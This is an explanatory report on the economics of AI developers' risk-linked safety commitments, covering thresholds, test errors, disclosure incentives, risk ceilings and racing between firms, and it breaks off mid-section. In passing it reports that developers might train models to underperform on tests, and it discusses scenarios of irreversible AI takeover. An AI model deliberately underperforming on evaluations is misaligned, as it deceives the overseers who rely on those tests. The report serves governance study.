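# Why AI developers accept or refuse commitments tied to measured catastrophic risk

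## What a risk-linked commitment asks of a developer

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises about what they will do if a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Such a promise is a risk-linked commitment if its requirements depend on how much catastrophic risk the developer or an outside assessor measures. The most common form is the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The promise requires little of the developer while models are far from capability X, but it may require a great deal once a model gets there. Whether a developer has reason to make the promise therefore depends on how likely a model is to reach capability X, how the developer would find out, and what it gains by having promised.

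### One commitment in detail

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

In Karnofsky's example, the trigger, meaning the result or judgement that brings the demands into force, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that does catastrophic damage. He roughly describes this person as having a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives more than 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance. He leaves open how much damage counts as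 catastrophic, but offers the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point.

If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined person from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One protection is of little use without the other, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

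Nobody can observe the trigger directly, because no one could responsibly run the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would have to give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, which get cheaper as they get less realistic. Researchers can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play a future model over chat, to learn which steps novices fail at and where advice helps most. Or they can ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method in 2024.

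The written questions are strictly easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a poor score is more informative than a good one. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that answers them all might still be useless to someone at a laboratory bench. If testers prompt a model badly or give it too few tools, they may overlook an ability it has, and the trigger will fail to fire on a dangerous model (a miss). If a model has memorised similar tasks from its training data, the trigger may fire even though the model is harmless (a false alarm).

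Developers guard against misses with a buffer, a safety margin that makes the trigger fire before the dangerous capability arrives. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. A wider buffer makes the trigger fire on more models that are not yet dangerous, and these false alarms still delay the developer.

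### What can serve as the trigger

Karnofsky's trigger is a capability threshold, a proxy for what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such thresholds with limits on risk itself, which other industries use. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

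For AI, the corresponding device is a risk ceiling, which caps the chance per month or per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives 1 percent a month as an example for existential catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds, but in 2024 they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend that a company first settle how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. A capability threshold set this way is a practical version of a risk limit, and its reliability depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

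A commitment can also require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that has promised a safety case may continue only if it can make this argument, so it must stop if it doesn't know whether the system is acceptably safe. Under a capability threshold, it could continue unless its tests showed danger.

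The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a model's failure on a capability test can serve as a simple safety case, showing that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that this argument was getting harder to make. On METR's research tasks, which were meant to occupy a skilled person for eight hours, models already did roughly as well as people do in the first two hours. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer has to argue from its safeguards and monitoring instead. A company that promised only to watch a capability threshold may therefore have to produce something much closer to a full safety case some years later.

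### When accepting pays

The developer's decision can be put in one line. Let B be the expected benefits of making the promise, M the cost of testing, p the chance that the trigger fires, and C the cost to the developer if it does. The developer accepts if

B > M + pC.

Equivalently, the developer accepts if p is below (B − M)/C. If B is 10, M is 1 and C is 100 (invented figures, in millions of dollars), the promise is worth making as long as the trigger has less than a 9 percent chance of firing. If better safeguards reduce C to 30, that threshold rises to 30 percent. Because p is the chance that the trigger fires, not the chance that the model is dangerous, false alarms raise it and missed dangers lower it.

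All of these quantities are measured against what the developer would have done without the promise. If a company would already lock away a model that could teach novices to build weapons, promising to do so adds little to its costs. If the promise would change the company's conduct, C includes the price of the safeguards. Painter reports a remark that an AI company with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop its research and move its whole team onto security to reach the level some commitments call for. C also includes revenue lost to delay and any ground lost to competitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

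An escape clause limits that last loss by letting a developer relax its commitment if rivals do not keep a similar one. To use the clause under METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky reproduces, the developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and must say openly that its own work is no longer safe. The clause makes the commitment easier to accept but also easier to abandon. Painter thought developers would very likely come under pressure to cross their own red lines on the grounds that someone else was crossing them.

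B, on the other side of the inequality, can come from several sources, and some take effect sooner than others. Customers, staff and investors who cannot inspect a model may trust a company more if it has said publicly what would make it stop, and that benefit starts on the day of publication. The firm may also benefit internally. Painter says that these policies have led companies to put more people and money into security and safety, because managers can see that a lack of safeguards might one day delay the next model.

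A credible promise might also lead legislators to regulate later or more mildly. But developers don't all want this, or don't always want it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. A company that already pays for safeguards can gain from a law that imposes the same cost on its competitors.

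Restraint by rivals is worth more than any of this, if it happens. The AI Futures Project suggests that once all companies trust the same risk assessments, each could ease off a little in response to the others, though it calls the arrangement very fragile because any company could defect and restart the race. A developer also has a selfish reason to want less risk overall. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster hits all firms, so a developer that holds back may be protecting its own future profits as well as everyone else's. The commitment brings this benefit only if a model that really is dangerous triggers it and the company then does what it promised.

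### Agreement among people who disagree

Karnofsky's main political argument for if-then commitments is that people can support them without first agreeing about the risk. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while those who think such capabilities will come very late, if ever, expect it to require little beyond the tests. In terms of the inequality, the sceptic believes p is close to zero, so the cost is close to M; the worried person believes p is high but puts a high value on avoiding the disaster. Painter makes the same argument and adds that this approach moves the debate from general intuitions about the speed of AI progress to particular dangers and how to test for them.

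The argument is good, but it works only if the sceptic trusts the tests as well as doubting the danger. Someone who thinks that AI models will never help a novice build a weapon, but expects cheap quizzes and wide buffers to trigger an alarm anyway, should put p well above zero and may reasonably refuse. The sceptic also sees no benefit in avoiding a disaster that was not going to happen, so the other benefits alone have to cover M. Karnofsky concedes that the compromise will not satisfy everyone. Tests can never quite rule out a dangerous ability, so some people who think the risks are huge and imminent will remain unpersuaded. Some on the other side doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance.

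The agreement is also easiest to reach while the danger looks remote, and a sceptic who signed because p was tiny has to reconsider once p is no longer tiny. In 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to his trigger. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) could quote OpenAI's assessment that some of its models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

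### The first policies and the Seoul pledge

According to Painter, METR worked out the request to companies in early 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Such documents, which set out how a developer tests for catastrophic risk and what it will do in response, are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

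In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme, a company is not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. The companies may define these by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France.

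Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, by METR's count. Ten of them were among the sixteen that had originally undertaken to do so, and the other two were Magic and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published no framework; IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Not every framework is a full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, and all twelve provide for revision.

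### Whether the promise binds

The most obvious objection to that last feature is that a promise binds nobody if its author can rewrite it. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches as long as they announce the changes and give reasons. Anthropic had already loosened parts of its policy by the end of 2024, after some experience of applying it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules just as its models were reaching the rules' most serious level for cyber capability. The rules had some effect, since OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of that kind, but the company was deciding both whether to stop and what would count as a reason to stop.

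Under the acceptance condition, the developer weighs B against M + pC before the trigger fires, so a small p makes the promise easier to accept. Once the trigger fires, p is 1, and the company has already spent M and benefited from some of the trust its promise earned. It now weighs all of C against what it would lose by breaking the promise. A developer can therefore sincerely make a promise that it later has good commercial reason to rewrite.

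Karnofsky himself doubts that voluntary promises can hold companies back when a lot of money is at stake, and thinks that regulation will be necessary, probably with international coordination. He defends early commitments as prototypes. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares them to a minimum viable product, which a company releases in a rough state and improves as it learns. On this view, early frameworks are meant to be revised, and critics would do better to ask how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. He thought that practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, and that legislators could then build on whatever had proved workable.

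Something like this has happened, about as fast as he imagined. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly uses companies' frameworks to hold them to account. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that applies the relevant parts of its voluntary framework to the requirements of the California law and the EU code.

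That record strengthens the prototype defence, but the defence still answers only part of the objection. A developer in California that ignores its own framework now breaks the law as well as its own commitment. However, the passage METR quotes refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company still sets them.

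## Theory for one developer: how measurement changes the cost

Making a test more accurate can raise or lower what a promise costs the developer, because fewer misses raise the cost and fewer false alarms lower it.

An example with invented figures shows why. A developer is deciding whether to promise that it will delay its next model if a test finds the model dangerous. The delay would cost 100 units (millions of dollars, say), and the promise would bring benefits worth 20. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous (its prior). It should make the promise, under the acceptance condition, if 20 is more than the cost of testing plus 100 times the chance that the test triggers the delay.

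### Fewer false alarms make the promise cheaper

Suppose the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 30 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 270 of the 900 safe ones. The trigger therefore fires 36.5 percent of the time, and almost three quarters of those alarms are false. This gives the promise an expected cost of 36.5 units, so the developer refuses.

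Suppose that 3 units of extra testing, perhaps spent on checking each alarm more closely, bring false alarms down to 5 percent. The test would then flag 95 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. The expected cost of delay falls to 14, and the extra testing brings the total to 17, which is low enough for the developer to accept the promise. The test still catches as many dangerous models as before.

In general, let q be the prior, d the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models on which it raises a false alarm. The trigger fires with probability

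p = qd + (1 − q)f.

Cutting f lowers p in proportion to 1 − q, so the developers most confident that their models are safe gain the most.

| Prior that the model is dangerous | Expected cost with 30% false alarms | Expected cost with 5% false alarms, including extra testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.65 | 8.9 | 21.75 |
| 10% | 36.5 | 17 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 53 | 9.5 |

A sceptic whose prior is 1 percent expects 97 percent of the cruder test's alarms to be false. That test has a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, so the sceptic expects a cost of about 31 units and refuses the commitment. If the rate falls to 5 percent, the same sceptic, with the same prior, expects a cost of about 9 units and accepts. Karnofsky's compromise with sceptics therefore depends on the quality of the tests.

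The developer whose prior is 50 percent refuses either way. Even a test with no false alarms would stop its model 47.5 percent of the time. The extra testing leaves the developer 17 units of benefit to set against the delay, so reducing false alarms could not persuade a developer whose prior is above about 18 percent. Such a developer would accept only if it lost less from a delay or received a larger benefit.

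### Fewer misses make it dearer

If the prior stays at 50 percent and the false alarm rate at 5 percent, the developer's expected cost, excluding testing, rises with the share of dangerous models the test catches. If the test catches 40 percent, the trigger fires 22.5 percent of the time and the expected cost is 22.5 units. If it catches 95 percent, the trigger fires half the time and the expected cost is 50 units. A benefit of 30 units would be enough to justify the commitment with the first test but would fall well short with the second, so improving the test gives the developer a good commercial reason to refuse.

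So whether better tests make promises less burdensome for a developer depends on which error has shrunk and how likely the developer thinks the danger is.

A developer can also reduce false alarms without improving the test, by raising the score threshold for the trigger. If the prior is again 10 percent, and a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 30 percent to 5 percent but misses half of the dangerous models, the trigger fires 9.5 percent of the time. The expected cost is then 9.5 units, compared with 17 units for the better test. A buffer has the opposite effect because it lowers the threshold.

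This accounting leaves out the harm from dangerous models that the test misses. Let D be the loss that the developer itself expects to suffer if it releases one. A dangerous model costs the developer 100 if the test catches it and D if the test misses it, so better detection lowers the developer's expected cost only if D is above 100. At a prior of 50 percent and D of 50, the expected cost is 37.5 with the weak test and 51.25 with the strong one. If D is 200, it is 82.5 with the weak test and 55 with the strong one, so the developer prefers the strong test.

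D includes lost customers, lawsuits and whatever the managers would personally suffer in a disaster. It leaves out harm to strangers, unless the managers care about it or the company has to pay for it. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so D is likely to be far smaller than the damage in the largest catastrophes.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Someone who decides alone normally has nothing to lose from free information, because they can ignore it. A risk-linked commitment removes that option. An alarm obliges the developer to delay, so learning of a danger has a cost. If the promise doesn't specify how thoroughly to test, the developer can minimize that cost by testing as little as possible. In the example with a prior of 50 percent, the promise costs 50 units with the strong test and 22.5 with the weak one. With no test, it costs nothing, because the trigger never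 fires. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has a related incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold.

Economists have studied a similar problem among sellers who can test their own products. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that, paradoxically, a seller will decline to test only if disclosing results is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so a seller does better to test and publish. If sellers must publish whatever they find, a silent seller can truthfully say that it never tested, so buyers have no reason to think its product worse than average.

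Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar tension when the hidden quality is how dangerous a product is. Given what firms already know, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers. But firms learn more about their products when they are allowed to withhold bad news, and this can make voluntary disclosure better for society. The same result holds when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect because firms don't mind revealing what they know.

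A risk-linked commitment is harsher than a disclosure rule in one respect, because the developer has to act on bad results as well as report them, so the incentive to stay ignorant should be at least as strong. Customers are also less likely to counter that incentive. People who buy a dangerous appliance are at risk themselves, so they have reason to be suspicious of an untested one. But most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be customers of the company that trained the model, so the company may lose few sales by staying silent.

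Some theory is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, describe Shavell's 1994 result that a duty to disclose leads to the best possible outcome and voluntary disclosure does not. That result requires buyer and seller to be equally well informed before the seller investigates, and Bar-Gill and Porat show that it fails when sellers start out knowing more about what they are selling. AI developers do start out knowing more. Before a developer runs any formal test, it knows how it trained the model, how its previous model scored and what its staff have seen the new one do.

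A developer that wants to appear careful can choose a convenient test rather than skip testing. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) analysed sellers who choose what information to generate about an asset and whether to disclose it. They concluded that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. Outsiders learn little from a pass/fail result on a dangerous capability about how close the model came to the threshold, which they would need to know to judge a buffer. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, a 2026 paper on hidden quality in AI markets, makes a similar point about benchmark results and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Developers can select what goes into them, and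 they benefit from concealment when no enforceable rule prevents it.

Companies have legal reasons to stay ignorant too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. It argues that unless someone requires documentation and examines it, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. The paper infers from this neighbouring industry that the problem will also arise in AI.

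### What outside testing and rewards would change

In the example, the developer needed no outside pressure to cut false alarms, because spending 3 units to do so saved it 22.5 in expected delay. It has no such incentive to look for misses, so an outside tester is most useful for finding those.

If an outsider chooses and runs the test, the developer can no longer lower the cost of its promise by testing less, but it can still refuse to promise. With a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, a developer that sees a 1 percent chance that its model is dangerous expects a cost of about 9 units and signs up, while one that sees a 50 percent chance expects a cost of about 53 and refuses. A voluntary scheme with good independent tests would therefore attract the companies that expect to pass. The others would join only if a law or suspicious customers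 made staying out expensive.

Outsiders don't have to test everything. If they find one in four of the dangerous models a developer has missed, a penalty of more than 400 units for each one makes a miss cost more on average than the 100-unit delay. If they find only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 units, which the developer may be unable to pay.

The AI Futures Project proposes a more intrusive arrangement, in which several third-party assessors would have the same access as employees and each would estimate a company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies. The group expects companies to resist. A company might train its models to do badly on tests, but the group thinks assessors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors review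 the company's research. It is less confident about pressure on the assessors, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand it. Outside testing may therefore remove a company's incentive to run weak tests but give it an incentive to influence the testers.

Rivals could also do the testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms have reason to test each other's products, because a proven violation can get a competitor's product blocked from sale. Testing by a regulator can displace this testing and even make firms try less hard to comply. Plambeck and Taylor find that relying on competitors works in industries with a moderate number of firms, each with a strong brand and high quality. This fairly describes the leading AI companies, but a rival can normally test only what a company has released.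 A commitment that also covers models in training or in internal use needs a tester with access inside the company.

Rewards for candour reduce what a developer loses by reporting bad news, and how large they must be depends on what they reward. If the developer with a prior of 50 percent is rewarded for each alarm it reports, the reward has to reach the full 100 units before the developer stops preferring the weak test to the strong one. The developer then collects the reward for false alarms as well. If the reward instead depends on running the strong test properly, whatever the result, 27.5 units is enough to make up the difference, but someone still has to check that the developer ran the test properly.

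Legal protection is a cheaper reward. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for developers, evaluators and public bodies that disclose a risk before they have a remedy for it. Without this protection, they thought, people might have strong reasons to suppress information that others need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends simple, anonymised reporting of incidents to a common database, but warns against blanket immunity for any company that passes a certification standard. The example shows that protection for reporting reduces a developer's loss from an alarm, whereas immunity for the harm lowers D and so reduces its loss from a miss as well.

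*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* relies more on obligation. If developers have to document their risk management and outsiders can read the documents, courts and the public can judge how careful a company was, and sparse documentation counts against it. This restores something like the suspicion that buyers of ordinary products have toward a seller who discloses nothing. A developer can no longer protect itself by not looking for dangers, although the requirement doesn't directly raise the chance of finding one.

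### A monthly cap and a deadline

The example assumed that a delay costs 100 units. In practice the cost depends on how long the developer needs to make the model safe, which depends on how well safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around uncertainty about how well that research works. In it, a regulator promises that the risk from an AI company (a lab) will stay below a monthly ceiling and that any new capability will arrive by a deadline. The same calculations would apply to a company that made both promises voluntarily.

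The ceiling follows the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month. The group supposes, for illustration, that the takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on safety cases might lower that chance to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Divided among three companies, that averages roughly 1 percent per company per month. The maximum for any one month would be higher, because the early months should be less dangerous than the late ones. The group calls the 1 percent figure enormously high by the standards of other industries.

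The deadline depends on how quickly a rival could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore allows every capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Limiting only the final date could let a rival overtake the lab at an earlier stage.

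The lab in the model has one resource, computing power, which doubles every six months. At full speed, it uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Stronger models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The lab covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

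Danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Safety research reduces both in the same proportion:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S),

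where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down without learning anything adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard as it was. Delay helps if the lab uses the time to build up S.

### Why both promises need a lower bound

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes and the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

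The lab has 30 months: the 18 that development takes at full speed, plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the reduction takes more than 34 months, and the lab must break either the ceiling or the deadline. To keep both, productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed level. A regulator that cannot rule out a lower figure cannot guarantee both promises, however it schedules the work, though it could guarantee either one by giving up the other.

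Meeting this bound is necessary but not sufficient, because a lab that devotes everything to safety never develops the model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that is sure to work. The lab spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

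Under this guarantee, customers get no service until month 30, so they lose all of the service's value in the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. The five-year loss is much smaller because service resumes in full after development ends, when there is far more computing power and the models are better. At the 0.69 bound, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the assumed productivity.

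If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, the plan of the same type with the smallest loss would give up 4.1 percent of five-year service value. The lab would work only on safety for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent if productivity was exactly as assumed.

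The gap between 13 and 4.1 percent comes from not knowing how well safety research works. Better evidence about this would reduce what the developer gives up by making the promise, much as a lower false-alarm rate did in the example. But tests of dangerous capabilities don't provide that evidence. They measure how much danger a developer faces, and according to Gan nobody has measured how many months of research would bring the danger down.

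### What the cap leaves uncertain

A cap on monthly hazard only weakly limits total risk. Thirty months at the scenario's ceiling would carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plans above have a much lower total risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

A cap can even increase risk if safety research is weak. Gan simulates a lab that slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety research. If safety research is half as productive but the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the lab falls 25 months behind and its risk rises to about 82 percent, because the hazard is lower but lasts much longer. Weaker research would probably also make full-speed development more dangerous. In that case, the same rule lowers the risk from about 94 to 88 percent but delays the lab by almost 33 months, and the deadline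 fails in both versions.

The benefit of a pause also depends on when the trigger fires. In a simplified version of the scenario, where the lab continues exactly as before after a pause, a one-month pause at the start removes about 8 percent of the total hazard. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. This favors a wide buffer, despite the false alarms. The result depends on old safety knowledge remaining useful for new models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete during the takeoff period and research becomes three times as productive, the best time for a one-year pause moves to month 9.2.

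A developer that doesn't want to commit to a delay of unknown length could promise to divide its computing power in fixed shares. Gan simulates a rule that reserves 25 percent for safety and leaves 7.7 percent for capability research. Development then ends at month 30 whether or not safety research works, so the developer knows the delay in advance, but it doesn't know how much the delay will reduce the risk. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points if safety research is as productive as assumed, and by 15 points if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance by 5 points.

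A developer can also avoid delay by promising to take the extra computing power only from customers. Gan (2026) considers this option in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, with a limit of 11.5 percent on the service value that customers lose during the takeoff period. If the developer does most of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent and every capability arrives on time. This gives far less protection than a year's delay, but a developer that fears its rivals may find the promise much easier to accept.

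All these numbers depend on judgements. The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent and the one-year deadline come from a single group, which offered its risk figures as examples. Gan derives the assumed productivity by treating the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a year's pause at the start. This implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. Forecasters gave misaligned AI a 25 percent chance of taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians between 5 and 10 percent.

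Lower risk estimates don't change the 0.57 and 0.69 bounds in Gan's calculations, but only because the ceiling falls with the risk. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, the same formula would put the first bound at about 0.35. A sceptic should therefore find it easier to commit to a fixed ceiling, as in the example with the test. The 13 percent loss is less stable than the bounds. It becomes 43 percent if the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, because customers would wait until month 48 of 60.

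Other assumptions favour the guarantee. The model assumes that the lab follows the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that early safety research fully protects later AI models. If only half of that knowledge carries over, the plan that begins with a year of safety research needs productivity slightly above the assumed value, and the guarantee at 0.69 no longer holds.

The rival enters the model only as a 12-month limit, which stays the same whatever the lab does. The AI Futures Project, however, expects China to respond. China might adopt similar rules, or it might speed up, in which case the group would relax the American ceiling. A slower American frontier would also leave China with less to copy.

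## Theory for competing developers: when restraint holds

How much ground a developer loses by promising restraint depends on how its rivals respond. It loses little if they slow down too, but if they press ahead, it may lose its lead while the danger stays almost as high.

*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is an early model of this problem. Fudenberg and Koh class it with static games, in which each developer makes one decision that it cannot revise. In such a game, the wish to finish first can lead a developer to sacrifice safety. What developers know about each other also affects the risk, but knowing more does not always make the race safer.

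Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be far ahead, level or far behind. A developer that cuts corners will beat a careful rival if they are level, but cutting corners makes no difference if one of them is far ahead. If the winner has cut corners, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. Developers that don't know their positions will both be careful. Each then has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. Cutting corners against a careful rival would raise the chance of winning to two in three, but the prize would survive only 60 percent of the time, so the expected value would fall to 40. If they learn that they are level, cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 60 instead of 50, so both do it. Because they are level a third of the time, learning their positions raises the overall chance of disaster from zero to 13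 percent.

When the chance of disaster is 20 percent instead of 40, telling developers where they stand has the opposite effect. Two developers that don't know their positions both cut corners, which is now worth 53. A developer that knows it is far ahead has no reason to cut corners, so the chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 7.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change course, as real developers can. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. Neither firm is in danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently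 end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this danger at once, because the existing AI model stays dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both start on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace, they follow the threshold at speed g. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) and no disaster can happen. If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

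1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If profits grow 10 percent a year when the firms advance together at full speed, and safety advances half as fast, the firms do better by pacing once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth ten years of current profit to each firm. Racing is worth 12.5 years of current profit if the hazard is 3 percent a year and 7.7 years if it is 8 percent.

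Firms will tolerate more danger when the race is more lucrative. For example, if α − β were 50 percent a year, they would prefer racing until the hazard reached 25 percent.

### What each firm would do by itself

Two firms that would both gain from pacing may still race, because each has to consider what the other will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria. In their main results, each firm follows a rule that sets its speed according to both firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. A pair of rules is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better in any situation by changing its rule while the other keeps its own. There are three cases.

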